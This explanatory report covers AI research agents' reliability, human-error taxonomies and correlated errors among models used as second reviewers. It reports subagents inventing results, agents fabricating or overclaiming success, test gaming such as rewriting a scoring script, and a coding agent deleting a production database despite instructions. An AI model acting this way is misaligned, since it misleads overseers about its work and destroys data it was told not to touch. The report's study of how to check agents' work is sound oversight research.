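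The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But when Kirgis's team read the logs and code, they found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results when the experiments failed. In the personas study, for example, the agent dropped its planned headline finding after an early test found no effect. Of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, 7 had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or do something similar.

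The logs also contained five cases in which a subagent, a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final draft. The researchers had told it to double-check its subagents' work, so it might have caught fewer without that instruction. The count includes only the false reports that the researchers noticed.

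The agents reported their negative results honestly, but the evidence behind them was weak. Both agents abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the tabular-data paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking. Tracing the numbers would not have caught this problem, because the agent drew too strong a conclusion from real results.

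Claude Opus 4.8, the model in both case studies, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. This result contradicts the case studies less than it seems to. A paper that claims 400 passes through the data when the agent ran 320 would fail the benchmark's check, but it might not count as reward hacking, since the difference need not make the conclusion more attractive. The instruction to double-check may also have helped in the case studies, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis's team repeated the tabular-data study with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

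### Differences between agents and between judges

Older results were mostly worse. *Into the Unknown* reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks in MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but verification confirmed none of these successes. Claimed and confirmed successes matched only when the surrounding system required verification before accepting a claim.

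Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown*, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90%. For OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 89% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 98% with GPT-6 Astra. The overall pass rate of 21 in 135 mostly reflects the weaker agents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are the newest models in any of these tests, so later models may well have lower error rates. When the same agent spent longer on a paper, its integrity score hardly changed. Agents that ran for longer did worse on average because the weaker agents were slower.

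GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, which is an obvious reason to be suspicious of its verdicts. The benchmark's makers compared those verdicts with the judgements of the scientists who had set the problems. Astra and the scientists agreed on all 41 judgements about whether a paper had achieved its stated aim, and on 83% of the major weaknesses that the scientists raised and the criteria covered. But the makers did not ask the scientists to audit the logs, so the comparison provides little evidence about the reliability of the integrity verdicts.

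*Beyond fabrication* tested those verdicts by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest failures in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in those of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bias by GPT-6 Astra towards OpenAI, its own maker, therefore probably doesn't fully explain the ranking. Claude was most lenient towards the agents of its own maker, Anthropic, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance. Nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed, so the pass rate of 21 in 135 depends partly on which model judged the papers.

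The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol for integrity, but the claim-to-evidence checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures come from eight submissions by Claude Opus 5.5 and seven by GPT-5.6 Sol, and an uncertified number is not necessarily wrong. Alfaqeeh's team suspects that the judge looked mainly at headline results, since it had only two or three criteria about numbers for each paper. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported those results correctly and been careless with the rest. If so, a human inspector who checked only a few headline figures would probably have passed its work too.

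## Human error taxonomies compared with language-model errors

A laboratory that wanted an agent to do part of a safety study would need to know which errors to expect, how often, and how likely its quality unit is to miss them. Engineers have asked similar questions about people since the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. In their method, human reliability analysis, an analyst identifies the errors people could make in a task, works out how those errors could lead to an accident, and assigns each error a probability. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put average performance at one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts and exceptionally good performance at one in every 10,000 to 100,000.

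### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by what the person understood and intended. His four classes are easiest to see in the rat study.

- A *slip* is a wrong action by someone who understood the task and meant to do it correctly. A technician reads 241 grams on the balance and writes down 214.
- A *lapse* is an omission by someone with the same good intentions. A phone call interrupts the technician, who then forgets to weigh the last rat.
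- A *mistake* is a wrong plan that comes from a wrong understanding. The technician thinks the study plan gives the dose per kilogram of feed, when it means per kilogram of body weight, and mixes every batch incorrectly.
- A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule. The technician fills in the weekend's temperature log on Monday without having read the thermometer.

A violation need not be malicious, and Kelly and Boring include violations by people who think they know a better way. Some definitions of human error exclude violations. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts only unintentional deviations.

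The class of an error affects which check will catch it. Repeating a weighing will probably catch a slip, and a checklist will catch a lapse. Neither is much help with a mistake, because a technician who misunderstands the study plan will repeat the error and tick the box in good faith. The work has to be checked by someone who understands the plan differently.

### How THERP and SPAR-H calculate a probability

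*Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Labs, 1983) sets out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which is historically the most widely used method. The analyst breaks a task into small steps and finds the closest match for each step in the handbook's tables. Each entry gives a nominal error probability and an error factor, which measures the uncertainty in that probability. For a probability of 0.001 and an error factor of 5, the plausible range is 0.0002 to 0.005. The analyst then multiplies the nominal value by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience. Finally, the analyst adjusts for earlier failures, multiplies the probabilities along each route to failure, and adds the results.

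SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, and 0.001 for an action, such as starting it. Both rates are derived from THERP. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors, which are conditions that make errors more or less likely, and multiplies the base rate by a number for each.

Suppose a technician has to dilute a drug with barely enough time (×10), under high stress (×2) and with little training (×3). The error probability is 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 0.06, or about one dilution in 17. With extra time, the time multiplier falls from 10 to 0.1 and the probability to 0.0006. Several bad factors can push the product above 1, so SPAR-H applies a correction when several are present, which would lower the 0.06 slightly.

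### When the second check also fails

A check by a second person is less useful when the two people's failures are not independent. THERP gives a formula for each of five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the probability that the second person would fail if the first person's failure had no influence.

| Dependence | Probability of a second failure after a first | N = 0.01 | N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
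| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) write all five dependence equations as one formula, a + (1 − a)N, where N is the checker's error probability when working independently and the degree of dependence a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With any appreciable dependence, a more skilful checker hardly helps. At the moderate level, a checker who is ten times as accurate misses 14% of errors instead of 15%.

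These five values of a had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate a from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor, because professional operators made too few errors on the simulator to be useful. If the first step fails w times and both steps fail m times, then a = (m − wN)/(w(1 − N)). The estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure, so the range is probably biased upward.

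When a model checks the work of its own copy, the cautious choice is to assume high or complete dependence between the work and the check. A SPAR-H analyst chooses the dependence level for people by asking whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and place, and whether the crew gets new cues in between. A copy that reviews a report minutes later, from the same files and with no new evidence, closely resembles the same crew.

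Complete dependence clearly holds for some errors, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule. When Claude Fable 5 left four planned runs out of its launch script and then took its checklist from that script, the check was certain to miss the omission. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, however, the researchers noticed five false reports from subagents, and the main agent caught all five, even though the subagents presumably ran on the same model.

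Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also provide indirect evidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not the newest ones. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, 165 problems that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, but small variations in the servers' arithmetic could still change the results.

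Outcome consistency measures how consistently an agent's repeated runs at the same task either succeed or fail. A task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the measure is the average over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while three successes in five score 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all the models tested, and the newer ones were not reliably better.

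Inconsistency between runs is bad for users, but it makes a second opinion from the same model more useful. For example, two agents could both succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40. Its consistency is 1, and a second attempt after a failure is useless because the two results are completely dependent. The second agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. Its consistency is 0.04, and its two attempts are independent, so the second fails 40% of the time whatever happened in the first.

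The two measures can be converted into each other. For an agent with overall failure rate f and consistency C, a = 1 − (1 − C)/(4f(1 − f)). If an agent has 60% accuracy and a consistency of 0.5, a is about 0.48, close to THERP's "high" level.

This conversion applies to an agent that repeats a task from the beginning. A copy that reads the first copy's report starts from that report's framing and errors, which probably increases the dependence. The NRC's newer dependence model, from 2021, handles this better than the five formulas because it is based on how the first failure changes the context of later actions. Researchers have also measured how often models share errors, and those measurements are a better guide than either method. Until a laboratory has such figures for its own agent, moderate dependence seems reasonable for slips that vary from run to run, and high or complete dependence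 for misunderstandings that every copy shares.

### Agent errors that fit Reason's classes

Many misattributed numbers look like slips. The agent set out to report an average and copied a neighbouring value instead.

Lost context resembles a lapse. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long project an early instruction may drop out or gradually lose its effect. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 drifted into odd personas and stuck to false claims during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

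Agents also make mistakes in Reason's sense. The agent that tried a few signals on tabular data did much of the work competently but wrongly concluded that no useful signal existed.

Gaming a test resembles a violation. For example, an agent asked to improve a program's score might rewrite the scoring script instead of the program. But a violation in Reason's taxonomy requires knowing the rule and deciding to break it, which is hard to establish for an agent. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The deletion was a violation if the agent disregarded the instructions, a lapse if the instructions no longer affected its behavior, and a mistake if it misjudged what its command would do.

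Rabanser and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any broken constraint as a violation, whatever the cause. They use GPT-4o to judge violations. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which would usually be a slip or a mistake in Reason's taxonomy. Newer models had markedly fewer violations of all kinds.

### Agent errors that do not fit

Plausible invention doesn't fit well into any class in the scheme. A technician who never weighed a rat knows the record has a gap and has to decide to fill it. A language model produces likely text, and the same process can yield a correct figure or an invented one, with no separate decision to deceive. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and a Canadian tribunal made the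 airline pay. "Mistake" is probably the nearest class, but an employee who misunderstood the policy would repeat the wrong answer until someone corrected them, whereas a chatbot might answer correctly the next time.

Agents are also sensitive to wording in a way that people mostly aren't. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. The effect on accuracy varied a lot between models, and the latest ones were only modestly better. Yet most models performed well when the researchers injected faults into their tool calls at a rate of 20%, or changed the format of dates and field names. A human technician, by contrast, would understand "weigh rats Fri AM pls" but would be stuck if the balance stopped working. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*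 (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that models react to changes that barely affect people's responses. Some researchers call errors that no competent person would make "alien mistakes".

People often hesitate before an error. They slow down, ask a colleague or write a question mark in the margin, and an inspector can use these signs. Agents may give no such sign unless asked. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then measured calibration, which is whether, for example, results with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and discrimination, which is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

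Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. An inspector needs discrimination more than calibration, because an agent that gives every result 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the inspector decide which results to check.

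Finally, agents differ from people in how they account for their own work. HRA analysts walk through a task with the people who do it and ask who does what and how long it takes. A worker may misremember or lie, but usually has some memory of the work. An agent's answer is newly generated text, and it may repeat an earlier false claim in the agent's context. Investigators therefore have to classify agents' errors mainly from logs, which show what the agent did but often not whether it disregarded an instruction or lost track of it.

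### Shaping factors with a counterpart in models

SPAR-H's eight factors can be compared with conditions that might affect an agent. The multipliers here are for human actions, and the agent conditions matched to the factors are suggestions.

| Factor | Human multiplier | Nearest counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10, or certain failure | Limits on running time or computation |
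| Stress | 1 to 5 | None that is obvious |
| Complexity | 1 to 5 | Length and difficulty of the task |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 3 | The model version and its training |
| Procedures | 1 to 50 | Instructions, including their exact wording |
| Ergonomics | 0.5 to 50 | Tools and data formats |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5, or certain failure | No fatigue, but long contexts may have a similar effect |
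| Work processes | 0.5 to 5 | The surrounding program, including any required checks |

Even where a counterpart exists, the size of the effect can be quite different. In SPAR-H, extra time cuts the error rate tenfold, but in *Into the Unknown*, an agent's integrity score hardly changed when it spent longer on a paper. More capable models are also not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem. As GAIA tasks became harder, outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others, and most models' use of computation became less predictable.

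Instructions and work processes seem to be the most useful SPAR-H factors to keep in a version for agents, because the instruction to double-check subagents may have helped the agent in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. That version would also need factors that hardly matter for people, such as the order of items in a list, which swayed Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets.

### Whether to adapt the method

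The best argument for adapting HRA is that agents could supply the data it has lacked. THERP's numbers come from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert judgement. Xiao, Chen and colleagues point out that most HRA methods rely on expert estimates, and that observing a one-in-1,000 error may take up to 1,000 trials. It could take more, because 1,000 trials would still have a 37% chance of showing no error. Few laboratories could ask a technician to repeat a dilution that often, but an agent could repeat the calculation 10,000 times, and using a fresh copy each time would avoid the effects of fatigue and practice. HRA can also be useful without numbers, because a second purpose of the THERP handbook is to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and practices that make errors more likely.

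One objection to using error rates is that they mean little unless the conditions stay the same. In classical reliability engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents because it is unclear whether reaching the right result by an unsafe route counts as a failure, the range of tasks is open-ended, and the conditions shift as software, data and users change.

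A GLP laboratory has an advantage over most laboratories on the first two points, since the study plan limits the tasks and a number that disagrees with the raw data is plainly a failure. The third is harder because, while a technician's error rate in March is a good guide to April, an agent's may not be if its developer replaces the model in between.

Reusing human error probabilities for agents would be riskier still. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) criticise THERP and SPAR-H even for human crews, because both assign fixed probabilities to individual operators, whereas at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 a whole crew held on to a wrong diagnosis for nearly 138 minutes. The researchers used language-model agents to simulate that crew and the one at Chernobyl. A moderator model gave the agents hidden guidance whenever they strayed from history, for example by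 recovering implausibly. Even with this guidance, the simulations' pass rates for realism were only 43.5% for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. These results are weak evidence about agents' own errors, but they give no reason to expect those errors to match a human crew's.

A laboratory could sensibly keep HRA's structure but measure its own numbers, and remeasure them after every change of model. Suppose copy A's reports contain 50 known errors and copy B, reviewing them, misses 30. B misses 20% of comparable errors in reports by unrelated authors, so N is 0.2. Yang and Park's formula gives a = (30 − 50 × 0.2)/(50 × 0.8) = 0.5, which is high dependence. If the laboratory halved N by making B a better reviewer, B would still miss about 28 of the 50 errors. If it halved a instead, perhaps by using a different model or giving B new evidence, B would miss 20.

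## Why copies of a model make the same mistakes, and what that does to second opinions

Quality units, referees and laboratories that repeat an experiment all provide second opinions. A second opinion is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. AI agents make second opinions easy to get, because a laboratory can run ten copies of a model almost as easily as one. But copies tend to miss the same errors, so ten may catch few more than one would.

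### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose a share c of all errors lies in a blind spot common to every reviewer, so that nobody notices these errors however often they look. Each reviewer catches any other error with probability d, independently of the rest. If n reviewers read a report, the chance that all of them miss a given error is

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^n

The table shows the result when d is 0.7.

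| Reviewers | Errors missed with no blind spot | Errors missed when c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

With the shared blind spot, five reviewers miss about 10% of errors instead of 0.24%, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 10%. Better reviewers of the same kind don't help much either. If the detection rate d rises from 0.7 to 0.9, five reviewers still miss 10%, but if the blind spot c shrinks by half, they miss only about 5%.

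A small trial could easily fail to reveal the problem. One reviewer in this example catches 63% of all errors. A laboratory that measured this and assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently would expect two reviewers to miss 14% of errors, not far from the true 18%. It would expect five reviewers to miss 0.7%, but the true figure is about 15 times higher.

Repeated review also raises the share of surviving errors that are in the blind spot, from about 27% after one review to about 98% after five. A sixth copy would find almost no more errors.

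### How many opinions a panel is worth

A panel often averages its members' scores or takes a vote, instead of acting on any single objection. The usual measure of such a panel is its effective number of independent opinions. If n reviewers' errors have the same variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent opinions would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

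m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. If r is 0, ten opinions count as ten, and if r is 1, they count as one. If r is 0.5, ten opinions count as about 1.8, and even a thousand count as less than 2, because m can never exceed 1/r. The same limit applies when someone combines several studies by one model into a safety verdict.

The effective number leaves out any bias that all reviewers have to the same degree on every question, because a correlation only measures how errors vary around their averages. It is also a poor guide when one objection is enough to stop a report. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is only 0.19, so twenty reviewers would count as 4.4 independent ones. That many independent reviewers would together miss about 1.3% of errors, but the twenty together miss 10%.

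### Independent programmers with shared faults

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and fail independently, the majority should be wrong only about three times in a million runs.

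Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could consult books but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, in which the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases in 1984.

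Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

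About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest as one explanation that compilers and tests catch the unusual faults and leave the common misconceptions. The same happens in the blind-spot model after several rounds of review. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and did not show that N-version programming never works.

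Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs. If failures were independent, this would equal the square of the average θ. The difference between the two is the variance of θ, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

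The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose a report has 100 errors, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each of 90 errors and an 80% chance of missing each of the other 10. On average, two reviewers will both miss 7.3% of the errors, even if they never communicate, because they tend to miss the same 10. If each reviewer instead had the average 17% chance of missing every error, they would both miss only 2.9%. A vote can make things worse on the hard cases. If each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority will get it wrong about 90% of the time.

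Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) requires the quality unit to be separate from the study staff. Eckhardt and Lee's result means that this separation cannot make the two groups' errors independent, even when everyone in both groups is human.

Engineers who design nuclear plants and other hazardous systems allow for shared failures explicitly. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a common cause, such as a design fault or a flood. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the method assumes a common cause disables every component in the group at once.

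For example, two pumps might each fail on one occasion in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one occasion in a million. If β is 5%, a common cause disables both about once in 20,000, or 50 times as often, and a third identical pump would hardly help. β plays much the same role as the dependence level in THERP. In the blind-spot example it would be 27%, the share of one reviewer's misses that every other reviewer also misses. Both models are crude because they leave out causes that affect two reviewers out of three, but they show why an engineer would buy a different kind of pump before a third identical one.

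### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. It kept the original specification and number of tests, but varied the agent system, the model and the programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests.

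Twenty-seven of these programs never failed in the million-case test. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. One condition in the specification depends on the smallest circle that can enclose three points. Many of the faulty programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake.

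The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about 10 times for the students' programs. This doesn't show that agents are more independent, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and raised the number of shared failures expected by chance. Within each programming language, shared failures were 17 to 155 times as frequent as independence would predict.

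Voting removed nearly all failures except those caused by a shared fault. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for all possible groups of three. Much of this drop came from outvoting one bad program, without which the single-program average would be about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed. The others failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times, so most of them seem to have had the same fault in at least two of their three programs.

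### How similar different models' errors are

Two large studies from 2025 found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

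(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In its simplest form, the measure counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agreed on 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. The team sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

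In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. One model from Google and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

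Random choice is a lenient baseline for judging whether models share errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are, as estimated from other models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges a panel of nine models is worth. The models, which came from seven families and were mostly released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with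 about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so some "errors" are minority opinions. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent models. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people across the study's three datasets. The comparison favours people somewhat, because people also supplied the correct answers.

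In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, although Spiro reports about 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

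The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two forecasters both give a 70% chance to an event whose true chance is 70%, their errors are identical whatever happens, although neither made a mistake. Some of the correlation is therefore shared luck. However, the Metaculus community's average squared error was about half that of the best model, so luck cannot explain all of the correlation. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation doesn't include this shared bias.

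These correlations can limit a vote's accuracy even among newer models. In an October 2026 benchmark, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% of them right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which model was right.

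The researchers blame correlated errors, but the panel also included weak models. Average accuracy was about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Trusting the vote would have been better than picking a model at random, but anyone who knew which model was best would have done better to use that model.

Some pairs of models don't tend to make the same mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 within one group but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. In Kohli's study, Claude and Gemini were the most alike of all the pairs, at 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and probably different versions of the models. Their different results are a good reason not to assume that a correlation found on one kind of work holds for another. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for reviews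 of safety studies.

### Where the shared errors come from

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. They differ only in their instructions, the material they are given and the randomness in how they generate text. This uniformity may help investigators recognise mass-produced papers, but it is a serious weakness in a review.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the random part of small models' errors from the rest, using questions that asked for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 when measured against the true answer, but close to zero when measured against the model's own average for the question. Repeating the question therefore removed random variation but left the model's misconception in place.

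This helps explain how agents can be so inconsistent between runs, as Rabanser and colleagues found, and still share blind spots. Suppose a model's estimates of a quantity range from 180 to 220 when the truth is 300. A reviewer might take the spread as a sign that the answers are independent, but their average will stay near 200 however many copies answer.

Different models had a correlation of about 0.59 in the same study, so using a different model reduces the problem but does not remove it. Spiro suggests three likely causes: developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods to make them helpful, and give nearly all of them a similar architecture. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. They also found signs that a different architecture may not be enough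 to make errors diverge, but nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes.

Models can also make the same mistake because the question is flawed. Some of the hardest items in the Colombian benchmark referred to documents that the models could not see, and one had contradictory figures in an answer option. In the interceptor experiment, some agents' programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. An unclear study plan could likewise mislead every reviewer in a laboratory, whether human or AI.

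Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models that made errors like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. A copy of the agent is therefore a risky choice for the quality unit, because a reviewer that reaches the same wrong answer as the agent will accept the agent's result.

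### Making the second opinion more independent

Using models from several developers is the easiest step, and it helps in some tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the solutions came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

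In judging tasks, using models from different developers can make almost no difference to the correlation between them. Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.42 for pairs of leading judges from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. In Kohli's study, changing the instructions had little effect, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

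*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading judge and an openly downloadable one. The open judges were less accurate, so giving them equal votes could make a panel worse. They would be more useful as extra readers whose objections a person checks. A weak reader can notice something the strong ones all miss, although the person has to check more false alarms.

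Checking a result with a different method can help more than checking it with another company's model of the same kind. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that sort documents into categories. The generative models shared errors with one another more often than with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that doesn't generate text. A laboratory could likewise check a study by repeating the analysis with another statistical method or measuring the result with another instrument. A replication that reuses the first agent's code and data checks much less.

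Tools that are not models also have weaknesses, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same as a model's. Statcheck and the claim-to-evidence checker, for example, follow fixed rules. A tool is not independent, however, if the agent writes it from its own misunderstanding, as Claude Fable 5 did with its program for checking that all its runs were complete.

The blind-spot model gives a rough idea of how much a different kind of check helps. In the earlier example, five copies miss 10.2% of errors, and a sixth lowers this to 10.1%. Suppose the laboratory instead adds a person who catches only 40% of errors, including 40% of those in the copies' blind spot. The share missed then falls to about 6%, although the person catches far fewer errors than any one copy.

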